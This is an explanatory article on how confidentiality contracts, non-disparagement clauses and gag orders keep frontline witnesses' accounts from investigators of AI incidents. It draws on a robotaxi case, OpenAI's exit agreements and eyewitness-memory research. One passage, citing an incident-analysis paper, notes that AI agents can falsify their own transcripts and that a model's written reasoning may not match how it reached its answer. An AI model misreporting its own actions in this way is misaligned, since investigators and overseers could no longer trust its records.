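# Confidentiality, gag orders and the loss of frontline testimony in AI incident investigation

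## What frontline witnesses know and how their knowledge is lost

Investigators of AI incidents try to find out why an AI system caused harm, or nearly did, and how to prevent it from happening again. They draw on records, such as logs and system documents, and on frontline witnesses, the people who were operating, supervising, testing or relying on the system when it failed. Many of these witnesses owe a duty of confidentiality to an employer or client, and a lawsuit, settlement or company inquiry can restrict them further after the event. Whether their accounts reach an investigator depends on contracts, employment law, what protection the investigator can offer, and how soon the investigator interviews them, since memory changes within days.

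### An invented case

In this invented case, a driverless taxi stops behind a delivery van at dusk. It sends a proposed path around the van to a remote-assistance operator, who advises the car from a distant office but does not steer it. The operator works for a contractor hired by the taxi company. She looks at the camera images and approves the path. Three seconds later the car pulls into the bicycle lane and hits a cyclist.

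The log records the time of the request, the path, the operator's answer, her user number and the sensor data. From the log alone, an investigator would conclude that she approved an unsafe path. But she also knows that the image from the right-hand camera often arrived late, including that evening. Operators on her shift had an unwritten habit of counting to three before they answered, but they dropped it when the queue was long because the contractor measured their response times. On two earlier shifts, she had seen a car set off toward a cyclist whom the late image did not show. Both times the car braked on its own and nobody opened an incident file. She reported the delay to her shift lead each time and heard nothing back.

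An investigator who has only the log might recommend more operator training. If the investigator also had her account, they would look at the camera link and the response-time targets, and ask what happened to the two reports.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a similar real incident. On January 12, 2026, in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without crashing. The facts in the preliminary report do not explain the agent's answer, and the agent is the obvious person to ask about it. The picture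 may have been old or unclear, or the agent may have drawn a conclusion from the four other vehicles that had already passed the bus.

The earlier warnings in Austin did become public. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), and Waymo had recalled its software in December. According to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the school district had also asked Waymo to stop driving during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused. But the district was an outside body, and the bus in the January incident carried its own cameras. The invented operator has neither advantage. Her warnings are in a contractor's files, and she may not be free to mention them.

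### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers have terms for the gap between a worker's job as the log records it and the job as she describes it. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, uses "work as imagined" for the assumptions people hold about how they or others should do a job, and "work as done" for what people actually do, in one case or routinely. He traces the distinction to French ergonomics of the 1950s. In his account, the gap is widest when the people who write the procedures work at another time and place from the people who follow them. He says the planners do their best with information that is incomplete, late and partly out of date. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams, in *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, add that one can study the difference without insisting that either side is right. This matters in an interview because a witness who expects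 a reprimand for every departure from procedure will describe the procedure instead of what she did.

Remote assistance shows the gap well. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey sent questions to seven autonomous-vehicle companies. Interiano (2026) replied for the driverless-truck company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, saying that the truck acts on a human suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. May Mobility's letter describes agents who approve driving choices that the vehicle proposes, much as the invented operator did, and a driving system that must validate whatever the agents suggest. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies gave some assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. These assurances describe work as imagined, whereas in Austin the car received a wrong answer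 and drove on.

One incident cannot show how often the safeguard fails, and all seven companies refused to disclose how often their operators intervene. Few people could describe the safeguard from experience. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

Investigators who ask a witness only about the crash can miss work as done. Ashraf (2026), in *Performance Analysis Technique*, warns that a focus on known failures overlooks the adaptations workers make in normal operations. Asking the invented operator early on how an ordinary shift went would bring out the habit of counting to three, which other questions probably would not.

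### Who the witnesses are

Frontline witnesses can be employees or contractors, and several kinds of work produce them:

- Safety drivers sit in a test vehicle, ready to take over. They know which manoeuvres they had stopped trusting.
- Remote operators know what the screen showed and how they understood the question. They may also see the aftermath. When a driverless Waymo struck a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, the NTSB recorded that a remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb.
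- On-call engineers answer the alarms when a running service fails. They know what they tried first and which alarms they had learned to discount.
- Evaluators test a model before or after release. They know which tests they dropped for lack of time and what worries they raised.
- Data labellers rate or tag the examples from which a model learns. They know what the instructions were and how people applied them under a quota.
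- Nurses and caseworkers who use an AI tool's scores or drafts know when they override it, and whether they have time to.

The best numbers concern engineers and customers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, against 13.7% in other cloud services. The gap may narrow as the services mature, since nearly half were still in development or preview and many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. Most of these incidents were slow or failed service, which few readers would call harm, but failures such as wrong or low-quality answers often came to light because a user noticed them.

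The same records show that a repair can hide the cause of an incident. Code bugs accounted for 21.5% of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, but only 7.6% of the fixes were changes to code. Engineers under time pressure often rolled the system back to an earlier version instead. A rollback in the log shows that the service recovered but not what was wrong, which the engineer may remember.

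Near misses are even harder to recover from records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking them in AI, although mature high-risk industries have such systems. Definitions contribute to this gap. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts events that nearly caused harm, but the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers mainly harm that has happened. Under the Act's definition, the two evenings when the invented car braked in time would not count.

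Proposals for investigating AI incidents have so far concentrated on technical evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes in detail the activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about an agent's tools that investigators need. Its table of this information does not include witness interviews, though the paper notes that users may hold some of the missing details. It also acknowledges weaknesses in the records. When the paper was written, for example, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. A model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer, and agents can falsify their own transcripts.

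Investigators still need logs as well as testimony. In health care, the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory cites a review which found very little overlap between the safety problems that different methods detect, and which recommends using the methods together. The same is likely to hold for AI. Often a witness is most useful for telling the investigator which records to ask for. Without the invented operator, for example, nobody outside the contractor would know to look for her two reports.

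### How memory fades and changes

Digital investigators first collect the evidence that decays fastest. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies this rule to AI systems and gives speed of decay priority over how much the evidence would prove. The evidence it lists is technical, such as serving logs, prompts and records of tool calls. By the same logic, a witness's memory should be among the first evidence collected.

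Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, tested how early questioning affects later recall. They split 90 mock witnesses into three groups. Ten minutes after the event, one group answered brief questions from an interviewer, a second answered similar questions from a chatbot, and a third gave no early account. A week later everyone had a full interview, scored against a list of 111 details. Those with no early account gave 38 correct details on average, compared with 52 for those who had spoken to an interviewer and 57 for those who had used the chatbot. Error counts did not differ significantly between the groups. A few questions on the day therefore preserved a good deal of detail, at least over one week and for people with nothing at stake.

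Witnesses can give an early account without an interviewer. In *The effect of response modality on witness statements*, Gomes, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed participants a film of a mock crime, then had some of them complete a self-administered interview, a set of prompts that a witness works through alone. Four days later, all the participants read a news report with misleading details. A week after the film, those who had given an early account, whether spoken or typed, still recalled the event in more detail than those who had not.

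People also come to remember details they only heard from others. In an experiment reported in *Memory conformity* (Gabbert, Memon and Allan, 2003), the two members of each pair watched different films of the same event without knowing that the films differed. Each film showed details missing from the other. Some pairs then discussed the event before everyone took a memory test alone. Of those who had talked, 71% reported at least one detail that they could only have got from their partner.

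*Memory Conformity Between Eyewitnesses* (Gabbert, Wright and colleagues, 2012) describes this effect in the 2003 search for the killer of the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh. Witnesses waited together in one room, and one mentioned a camouflage jacket. Several others then described the jacket to the police, who put it in a national alert. Surveillance footage showed a grey hooded sweatshirt. The paper also cites two studies in which friends and couples adopted each other's errors more readily than strangers did. Colleagues on a shift are more like friends than strangers, and they will talk. Even a well-meant group debriefing on the morning after an incident can leave an investigator with several matching accounts that all come from one person.

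Witnesses who had to act during an incident can also remember it less well than those who only watched. Hope, Blocksidge and colleagues (2015), in *Memory and the Operational Witness*, put 76 Canadian police officers through a staged hostage scene in pairs, with one officer responding and the other only watching. Those who responded later recalled fewer correct details of the critical phase, and the difference was associated with their higher heart rates. When officers described the scene in their own words, at least 92% of what they said was correct, but they answered only 57% correctly on 94 specific questions of the kind investigators ask after shootings. Of all the officers, 18% reported that the armed man had pointed a gun at them, when it had never left his waistband. A remote operator at a screen is under less strain, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but it probably still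 helps to let a witness talk before asking specific questions.

Even a fresh and honest account has limits. The invented operator saw only a few camera images, and she cannot say whether the car would have taken the same path without her approval or whether engineers already knew of the delay. She also has an incentive to remember her two warnings more clearly than her haste that evening, while her shift lead has the opposite incentive. Hope and colleagues suggest that officers who expect scrutiny report cautiously, which keeps their accounts accurate but may leave things out. Hindsight can also distort testimony. Hollnagel complains that investigations slip into stories of the form "if only they had done X", and witnesses can do this to themselves. Once the operator knows about the cyclist, the late image may seem more alarming than it did when she pressed the button. Her written reports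 from before the crash don't have this problem, which is another reason to find them.

### Two meanings of confidentiality

Several legal restrictions could keep this operator from telling an investigator what she knows. When she took the job, she signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal information the other party calls confidential. Her contract may also contain a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticizing a company, even with criticism based only on public facts.

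After the crash, the taxi company expects a lawsuit and issues a litigation hold, an instruction to preserve documents and data. The hold doesn't preserve what she remembers. The company's lawyers may interview her, and legal privilege may then apply to the interview. Privilege lets a party withhold certain communications with its lawyers and work that its side prepared for litigation. Later, a court or an arbitrator could issue a gag order, which forbids someone to speak. A settlement or other contract could also contain a gag clause, which has the same effect.

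Other arrangements help her. A safety investigation is meant to find causes and prevent a recurrence, and leaves blame and damages to others. The NTSB's inquiry in Austin, for example, has the stated goal of determining the probable cause and issuing recommendations. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation. A confidential reporting system collects reports of errors and near misses, removes identifying details and publishes the lessons.

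The word "confidential" can refer to employer secrecy or witness confidentiality, which can have opposite effects on testimony. Employer secrecy is a witness's duty to the company not to disclose what she knows, and it can keep her account from investigators. Witness confidentiality is a promise by an investigator or reporting body not to reveal who she is, which can help investigators get her account because she has less to fear from giving it. A witness who is told that an interview is confidential needs to know who is making that promise and who will not be told what she says.

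In Aurora's letter to Senator Markey, Interiano describes operational details of remote assistance as highly sensitive proprietary information and offers a briefing that would protect them, which is an example of employer secrecy. The letter also describes a programme through which employees can report safety concerns, with a strict rule against retaliation. That rule may well encourage people to speak up, but it is easy to mistake for witness confidentiality. The reports go to Aurora's own safety organisation, and a promise not to punish an employee does not keep her name from her employer.

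Employers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and passengers' personal data. Witness confidentiality has a drawback, since a company cannot easily answer an account when it does not know who gave it. It also cannot always hide the witness. Aurora links every remote-assistance session to the specialist's user ID. If the invented taxi company does the same, an investigator cannot hide the operator's identity by leaving out her name once she describes the session that ended in the crash. She is harder to identify from her account of a camera that lagged for weeks, because anyone on the shift could have given it.

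## Reading the contracts that bind a witness

Before the remote-assistance operator in the invented case talks to an investigator, she needs to know what she has signed. There may be several documents, because companies ask for confidentiality when they hire someone, sometimes during the job, and often when the person leaves. Some of the terms will be enforceable against her. The law overrides others, sometimes only when she speaks to certain people, and she probably can't tell which from reading them.

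*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) cites a survey of 33,000 workers and 1,800 firms in which NDAs covered 57% of the American workforce and 88% of firms used them for at least some staff. Coverage ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services, which includes much software work.

No private contract excuses a witness from a lawful subpoena, which is an official order to testify or hand over documents. But witnesses volunteer many accounts, especially early ones, and a contract can easily stop them from doing so.

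### What counts as confidential

The definition of confidential information is the place to start, because it determines what an employee must keep secret. A narrow definition lists items such as source code, sensor designs and passengers' data, while a broad one covers nearly everything. Sockin and colleagues obtained an employment contract from the Weinstein Company, a film producer, that covered non-public information about the "personal, social, or business activities" of the company, its executives and its contracting parties. They also quote a contract from a 2016 case before the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces workers' right to organize. It forbade employees to disclose confidential information to anyone outside the employer's staff, which would include a safety investigator. Under terms like these, the operator's late camera images and her shift's habit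 of counting to three are both confidential.

US courts have enforced NDAs more readily than other limits on departing workers, such as bans on joining a competitor. A company can stop the operator from selling the design of its camera system, but it has less power to stop her from describing the system to a government official. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects individuals from liability under any federal or state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law (U.S. Code, 2021). It also protects disclosures in court filings made under seal.

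The requirement of a suspected violation fits safety investigations badly. The immunity should cover the operator if she suspects that the taxi company broke a road-safety rule or failed to report a crash, but it may not if she only thinks the camera link is dangerous, since a late image might break no law. The National Law Review noted that the immunity also apparently doesn't cover claims on other grounds, such as breach of fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty that some employees owe. PolicyRisk points out in a summary of the statute that the immunity doesn't excuse anyone who obtains material without authorization. The operator can describe what she saw at work, but she should not log in to a system she has no right to use in order to prove it.

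Employers must mention the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs confidential information, though a reference to a company reporting policy is enough. An employer who leaves the notice out cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from that employee in a trade-secret case. Leaving it out does not cancel the NDA, but the notice is worth checking for because it may be the only way an employee hears of the immunity.

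### Criticism, even when it is true

A non-disparagement clause restricts more speech than any definition of confidential information. In one that Sockin and colleagues quote, the worker promises never to make any statement, directly or indirectly, that disparages the goodwill or reputation of the company or its officers. An accurate statement can still be disparaging, so the operator could breach this clause by telling a reporter that the camera images had been late for weeks, even after the taxi company had admitted the delay.

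Three states have restricted such terms for workers who report unlawful conduct:

- California, since January 2019, forbids employers to demand a non-disparagement agreement that denies employees the right to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace, whether as a condition of the job or in return for a raise or bonus. The law applies to older contracts too.
- New Jersey, since March 2019, refuses to enforce contract terms that hide the details of a discrimination, retaliation or harassment claim.
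- Illinois, since January 2020, voids terms imposed by the employer alone that prevent truthful statements about alleged unlawful employment practices.

Only California's wording is broad enough to help many AI witnesses, and even there the operator would have to connect the late images to something unlawful at her workplace.

The federal National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. If several operators complained jointly that response-time targets pushed them to approve paths too fast, they would have a good claim to protection. Their claim would be weaker if they criticised the taxi itself without linking the criticism to their working conditions. The Act does not cover independent contractors or supervisors, who may include the operator's shift lead.

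### Telling the company first

Some contracts and staff handbooks require workers to notify the company, or get its approval, before they speak to anyone outside. A company can reasonably route press enquiries through one office, but not reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets. The SEC's Rule 21F-17, as reproduced by FindLaw, bars anyone from taking "any action to impede" an individual from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. The ban includes enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, with an exception for certain information from the legal representation of a client. eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* shows that the rule was still in the federal regulations in June 2026.

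The SEC has enforced the rule against the wording of documents as well as against threats. It penalized the engineering firm KBR over a confidentiality agreement, which KKC's *Rule 21F-17 Violations* calls the first such case. In 2021 the SEC settled with a broker-dealer whose compliance manual had forbidden employees to contact any regulator without approval from the legal or compliance department. According to JD Supra, the manual included this ban for more than four years, and every employee had to agree to follow it. Mondaq describes another settlement, with an employer that gave separation pay only to workers who declared they had filed no complaint with a federal agency.

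The SEC has applied the rule to an officer of a privately held company, which matters because many AI companies have no publicly traded shares. Cooley PubCo's *What does it mean to impede a whistleblower’s ability to communicate* describes how the SEC charged an officer of NS8, a private technology company, after he allegedly cut back an employee's access to its computer systems when the employee raised concerns. Because the rule protects any "individual", the SEC has also applied it to agreements with a financial firm's clients, as The National Law Review reports. The rule should therefore also protect an operator who works for an AI company's contractor.

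Rule 21F-17 may not cover what she has to report. A late camera image is a securities matter only if it bears on something investors were entitled to know, for instance if the taxi company had assured them that no remote answer could cause a crash. The rule gives no right to talk to the NTSB or a state road regulator. Its reach is also in some doubt. Bishop questions the legal basis for the enforcement campaign in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, and when companies settle, the courts don't rule on the question.

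Even a lawful notice clause delays the investigator. A clause that requires ten days' notice would postpone the first account by longer than the week in which Dando and Adam's mock witnesses lost so much detail, and it would let the company's lawyers talk to the witness first.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Two harsher terms, forfeiture of equity and secrecy about the agreement itself, became public in May 2024 through a dispute at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked there for two years on governance and safety, mainly on forecasting, announced in April that he had resigned. On May 11 he disclosed on the forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. By refusing, he gave up equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, cites press estimates that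 the equity was worth between $1.7 million and $2 million.

Six days later the journalist Kelsey Piper set out the terms in Vox. Departing employees who signed could never again criticize OpenAI, do anything that might damage its finances or reputation, or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. The practice appears to have gone back to 2017. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz said it stayed unknown for so long because everyone before Kokotajlo had signed and then could not talk about it.

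OpenAI retreated quickly, contacting Kokotajlo within three hours of Piper's article. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity, apologized, and said he had not known about the clawback provisions. Vox then published evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on them. OpenAI told current and former staff in a memo that it had never cancelled vested units, whether or not people had signed. The company promised to drop non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from it unless the obligation was mutual. Five people have since said publicly that OpenAI released them. According to a LessWrong post co-written by the researcher Adam Scholl, over 500 people may have signed.

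By refusing to sign, Kokotajlo kept the right to criticize OpenAI, but he was still not free to disclose what he knew. As he pointed out at the time, he still owed the company the confidentiality he had promised when he joined. An investigator who hears that a witness "didn't sign" should ask which document the witness means.

In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's allegedly restrictive non-disclosure agreements. Their letter, described in Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024), alleged that OpenAI had made employees waive their federal right to whistleblower compensation, and asked for a fine for each improper agreement. The SEC would not say whether it had received a complaint. Five senators wrote to Altman the same month, and Senator Chuck Grassley asked in August about any SEC investigation. According to AIWI, nobody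 has publicly disclosed whether the SEC took any action. The affair helped prompt an open letter on a "right to warn" and bills to void such terms.

The law on forfeiture is less clear than the retreat might suggest. Rule 21F-17 should prevent a company from cancelling someone's equity because they went to the SEC, and the settlement over separation pay supports that reading. Whether a company can cancel equity over reports to anyone else depends largely on state law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, think there is some chance that courts would refuse to enforce such restrictions against genuine whistleblowers. They also point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so any other AI developer could propose the same terms.

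A company may have good reason to keep the size of a severance payment private. But when it also hides the agreement's restrictions, the next person to leave cannot find out that others faced the same demand or that someone refused it. An investigator may take a former employee's silence to mean there is nothing to tell. Rule 21F-17 should prevent a company from using a confidentiality clause to hide the agreement from the SEC, but safety investigators have no equivalent rule.

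### The DeepMind protest

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had a lifetime clause in its ordinary employment contracts, so staff accepted it before they had anything to report. Research engineer Sofia Liguori drew attention to the clause in October 2026. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had worked on routing electricity more efficiently and resigned over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She then criticized the company publicly despite the clause. Colleagues found similar terms in their own contracts, according to *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (Ette Media, 2026).

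On November 3 the Washington Post reported that it had seen one of these contracts, which banned criticism even after employment ended, with no end date. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account of the report, adds that dozens of staff had joined a discussion of the contracts on an internal platform, where some posted emoji alluding to Orwell's *1984*. Two current employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of consequences at work, told the Post that the clause made it harder to warn the public about AI.

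Google replied that it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and that it had recently removed the post-employment ban from new contracts. It also pointed to its internal channels for raising safety concerns. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), the staff wanted Google to rewrite the old contracts, but it did not. The number of people covered by the lifetime clause is not public.

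Google's promise does little for an incident investigator. It concerns criticism by people who have left, and someone who was on duty when a system failed last week most likely still works there. It also would not release anyone from a duty to keep technical information confidential. Liguori's case differs from incident testimony, since she objected to contracts outside her team's work. Spider's Web rightly notes that criticizing an employer does not make an employee impartial, and that an insider can misjudge a risk or lack the business context. These are reasons to check an insider's account against the logs, but they hardly justify preventing the insider from giving it.

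UK law protects these employees more than their contracts suggest. The Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any agreement that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can include a report of danger to someone's health or safety. The worker must reasonably believe that the information shows such a danger and that disclosing it is in the public interest. A report to a newspaper must meet stricter conditions than one to the employer or an official regulator. As Radar Digital notes, the law protects some reports by people who have already left, but it does not protect public criticism in general. A DeepMind engineer who reported a dangerous failure to the right regulator would be in a strong position, but the Act might not help if the same engineer published an essay against military AI.

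### Why a doubtful clause still silences people

One DeepMind employee said that if the clause can't be enforced, "the reason is to basically intimidate people" (quoted from the Post in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). Whatever Google intended, simple arithmetic shows how such a clause can deter people.

*Illustrative calculation.* Suppose a former employee holds $2 million in vested equity, close to the top estimate for Kokotajlo's. She has seen a dangerous failure and would gain nothing personally by describing it. Let *p* be the chance that speaking costs her the equity. Her expected change in wealth is then:

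expected change = personal gain − *p* × $2,000,000

If her lawyer tells her that the clause is almost certainly void and puts *p* at 1%, speaking costs her $20,000 on average. At 5% it costs $100,000, and even at 0.1% it costs $2,000, while staying silent costs nothing. The $2 million comes from a real case, but the probabilities are assumptions.

The expected loss also understates the deterrent for someone with most of her wealth in one company. Suppose the $2 million is 85% of her wealth, the same share that Kokotajlo's equity was of his family's. Suppose also that each halving of her wealth would hurt her equally, a common assumption in economics. She would then be willing to pay about $44,000 to eliminate the 1% risk, more than twice the expected loss of $20,000.

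A threat can work even if the company never carries it out. OpenAI said that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity, but hundreds of people may still have signed. Defending against a lawsuit can also be ruinous even if it fails, and Bullock and Arnold argue that the threat of being sued could deter whistleblowers even where the suit would not succeed. Liguori had been ready for Google to fire her, but she said in an interview for *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) that "being sued by Google is different".

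The calculation leaves out conscience. A witness who thinks her account might prevent a death may accept a large loss. Kokotajlo took a far worse gamble than the one above when he turned down the agreement, since for all he knew, refusing meant losing his equity. But an investigation that depends on people like him will miss most witnesses.

A witness may also gain financially by speaking. The SEC's whistleblower programme has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold, or roughly $5 million each on average. Such an award would outweigh the risk in the example many times over, if she could count on getting one, but the programme covers securities violations, and many safety failures involve none. The alleged waiver in OpenAI's agreements matters because it would have removed the one financial reason to speak.

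An investigator can usefully focus on lowering *p*. A spoken assurance that the company won't enforce a clause lowers it somewhat, though managers change and companies can reverse their decisions. A signed amendment lowers it much further.

### Data labellers and other contractors

The invented operator has no equity to lose, but she can lose her job. A data labeller on a task-by-task platform can lose access to the next task without being formally dismissed. The survey figures on NDAs are broken down by industry and do not show how many labellers or remote operators have signed one. Sockin and colleagues mention a case from other platform work. Uber required drivers to sign an NDA if they wanted its help after a bad experience on the job, such as a carjacking, so the NDAs covered the drivers with the most to say about what went wrong.

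Contract work also adds a second company. A labeller may owe secrecy to a staffing firm, which has promised secrecy to the AI developer, and either might object if she talks. The legal protections fit her unevenly:

- The trade-secret immunity extends to contractors and consultants, and Fisher Phillips advises employers that they owe contractors the notice of it as well.
- Rule 21F-17 applies whatever her employment status, but only to possible securities violations.
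- The National Labor Relations Act covers the operator if the contractor employs her. It does not cover a labeller who is genuinely self-employed.
- The three state laws concern employees, so a self-employed labeller cannot assume that they apply.

A labeller working outside the United States under a local contract will depend mostly on local law and may have no practical way to use any of these protections.

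An investigator can get around part of this by asking the developer and the contractor to sign a short release covering the incident, addressed to the workers by name or by shift. A company that wants its remote operators to cooperate loses little by signing. If it refuses, the investigator at least knows that some people have not been free to talk.

### What happened when states narrowed NDAs

*Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence*, by Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, offers some evidence on what workers do when the contracts loosen. It treats the laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois as a natural experiment, using reviews from Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers. It compares how reviews changed after each law in industries that use many NDAs and in industries that use fewer, then compares that difference with the same difference in states that had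 changed nothing. The final version appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2026.

The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports the main results. The average employer rating fell by about 6%, mostly at firms that already had low ratings. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more under "Cons" and no more than before under "Pros". They also became less likely to conceal aspects of their identity, by an average of 20% in the 2022 working paper. The researchers interpret these changes as more reporting of past or current bad experiences rather than a sudden decline in workplaces.

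This is good evidence that broad NDAs suppress bad news about employers, but the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI incidents. The laws freed people to report unlawful conduct, and a review about a bullying manager reveals no trade secrets. The operator's account is about a product, and it wouldn't make sense unless she discussed the camera link. She is also easy to identify because the log holds her user number, while a reviewer at a large firm can usually stay vague. The working paper's finding about news coverage does seem transferable. Coverage of NDAs explained 20–30% of the effects on ratings and on concealment, which suggests that a right to speak has more effect when people have heard of it.

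*Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, by Cheng, Li and Yang, is closer to incident investigation. It compares workplaces in states that restricted NDAs with workplaces elsewhere, before and after the change. In the restricting states, inspections prompted by whistleblower reports to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, rose significantly, and so did reported violations. The increase was larger in industries that rely heavily on NDAs and at firms with longer working hours. Employee injuries then fell at the workplaces that had these inspections.

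However, injuries rose at the same companies' workplaces in other states once the inspections began. The abstract does not establish why, but companies may have moved attention or risky work from one place to another. Whatever the reason, a company that frees its staff to speak in one state could have the same problem elsewhere.

This study bears directly on AI systems that can injure workers, such as warehouse robots. It is weaker evidence about the cyclist in the invented case or about harm from a chatbot. OSHA has inspectors, a complaint procedure and the power to order repairs. If a remote operator reported to an agency with none of these, a narrower NDA would produce a report but perhaps no action.

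### What a company may fairly keep secret

Narrow NDAs serve a purpose. If any employee could publish a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, a competitor could take years of work for free. Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad whistleblower law might let disgruntled staff hand technical secrets to competitors without penalty. NDAs can also protect security, because attackers can learn how to exploit an unrepaired flaw from a public description of it. The evidence in an AI incident often belongs partly to someone else, since it may include a passenger's face or a user's private conversations.

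These reasons justify limiting what a witness discloses and to whom, but they do little to justify a non-disparagement clause, which restricts even statements that reveal no secret. A company that wants good incident reports could drop that clause and keep a narrow NDA with an explicit exception for safety.

Few AI companies have stated such an exception clearly. In the January 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, a set of company ratings that AIWI cites, only Anthropic got the full 10 points for stating that its NDAs and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google each got 7, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got zero.

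The following is a model exception for an employment or contractor agreement, which a lawyer would need to adapt to local law:

> Nothing in this agreement, in any other agreement with the company or its clients, or in any company policy prevents the signer from reporting an AI incident. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or came close to causing it, whether or not anyone broke the law. The signer may describe the event, its background and any earlier warnings to a government body, a safety investigator working for one, or the signer's own lawyer. The signer need not tell the company before or after reporting, and may show the recipient this agreement. The company will not end the signer's work, or withhold or cancel pay, equity or severance, because of such a report. The signer may keep any whistleblower award. The signer will report in confidence and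 leave out model weights, passwords, details of unrepaired security flaws and users' personal data unless the recipient needs them to understand the incident. These terms cover employees, contractors and the staff of subcontractors, and continue after the work ends.

The words "whether or not anyone broke the law" cover disclosures that the trade-secret immunity leaves out, and "came close" covers the two evenings when the invented car braked in time. The reference to clients matters for the operator because her contractor cannot release her from a promise to the taxi company unless the taxi company agrees, so both companies would have to sign. The contract would still need the statutory notice about trade secrets.

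This wording would not satisfy the DeepMind staff, who want to be able to warn the public. It leaves out journalists because they have no duty to keep a trade secret or a passenger's data confidential. But without a non-disparagement clause, the operator could still say publicly that she thought the service was unsafe, and share the details of the camera link only with the investigator.

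## Taking first accounts after a workplace accident

A witness whose contract allows her to talk may still give a poor account if the first interview goes badly. Workplace-safety investigators have practical advice on how to conduct that interview. Two American disasters in April 2010, the explosions on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig and in the Upper Big Branch coal mine, show what can go wrong. Officials caused some of the problems in those cases.

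### The first hours and days

OSHA (2015) advises employers to interview witnesses as soon as the site is safe and secure, because memories fade. CSRA's *A Guide To High-Quality Incident Information Collection From Interviews*, from a construction-safety research group at the University of Colorado, adds that just after an accident people may be in shock and too confused to take part properly. An investigator can deal with both problems by taking a short account that day and holding the full interview after the witness has slept.

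After the invented taxi crash, the work would go roughly in this order:

1. Look after the operator. CSRA's guide puts a question about the person's wellbeing before any other. She should come off the queue, phone home if she wants to, and be free to leave.
2. Keep the witnesses apart until each has given an account. The U.S. Forest Service's *Accident Investigation Guide* (2005) recommends this for individual statements. Remote operators may never share a waiting room, but they probably share a group chat. The investigator should ask them to keep the crash out of it, and save whatever they have already written.
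3. Let her tell it in her own words without interruption, with blank paper for a sketch of the screen. It is better not to show her the log yet, since she may fit her story to it.
4. Ask questions only when she has finished. CSRA's guide warns that "why" can sound like an accusation, and prefers "what" and "how". "What was on the screen when the request came in?" will get more from her than "Why did you approve it?" If she goes quiet, wait.
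5. Write down who was there. OSHA's checklist covers where the supervisor, fellow workers and other witnesses were at the time. Here that means the operators at nearby desks, the shift lead and anyone at the taxi company who was watching the same car.
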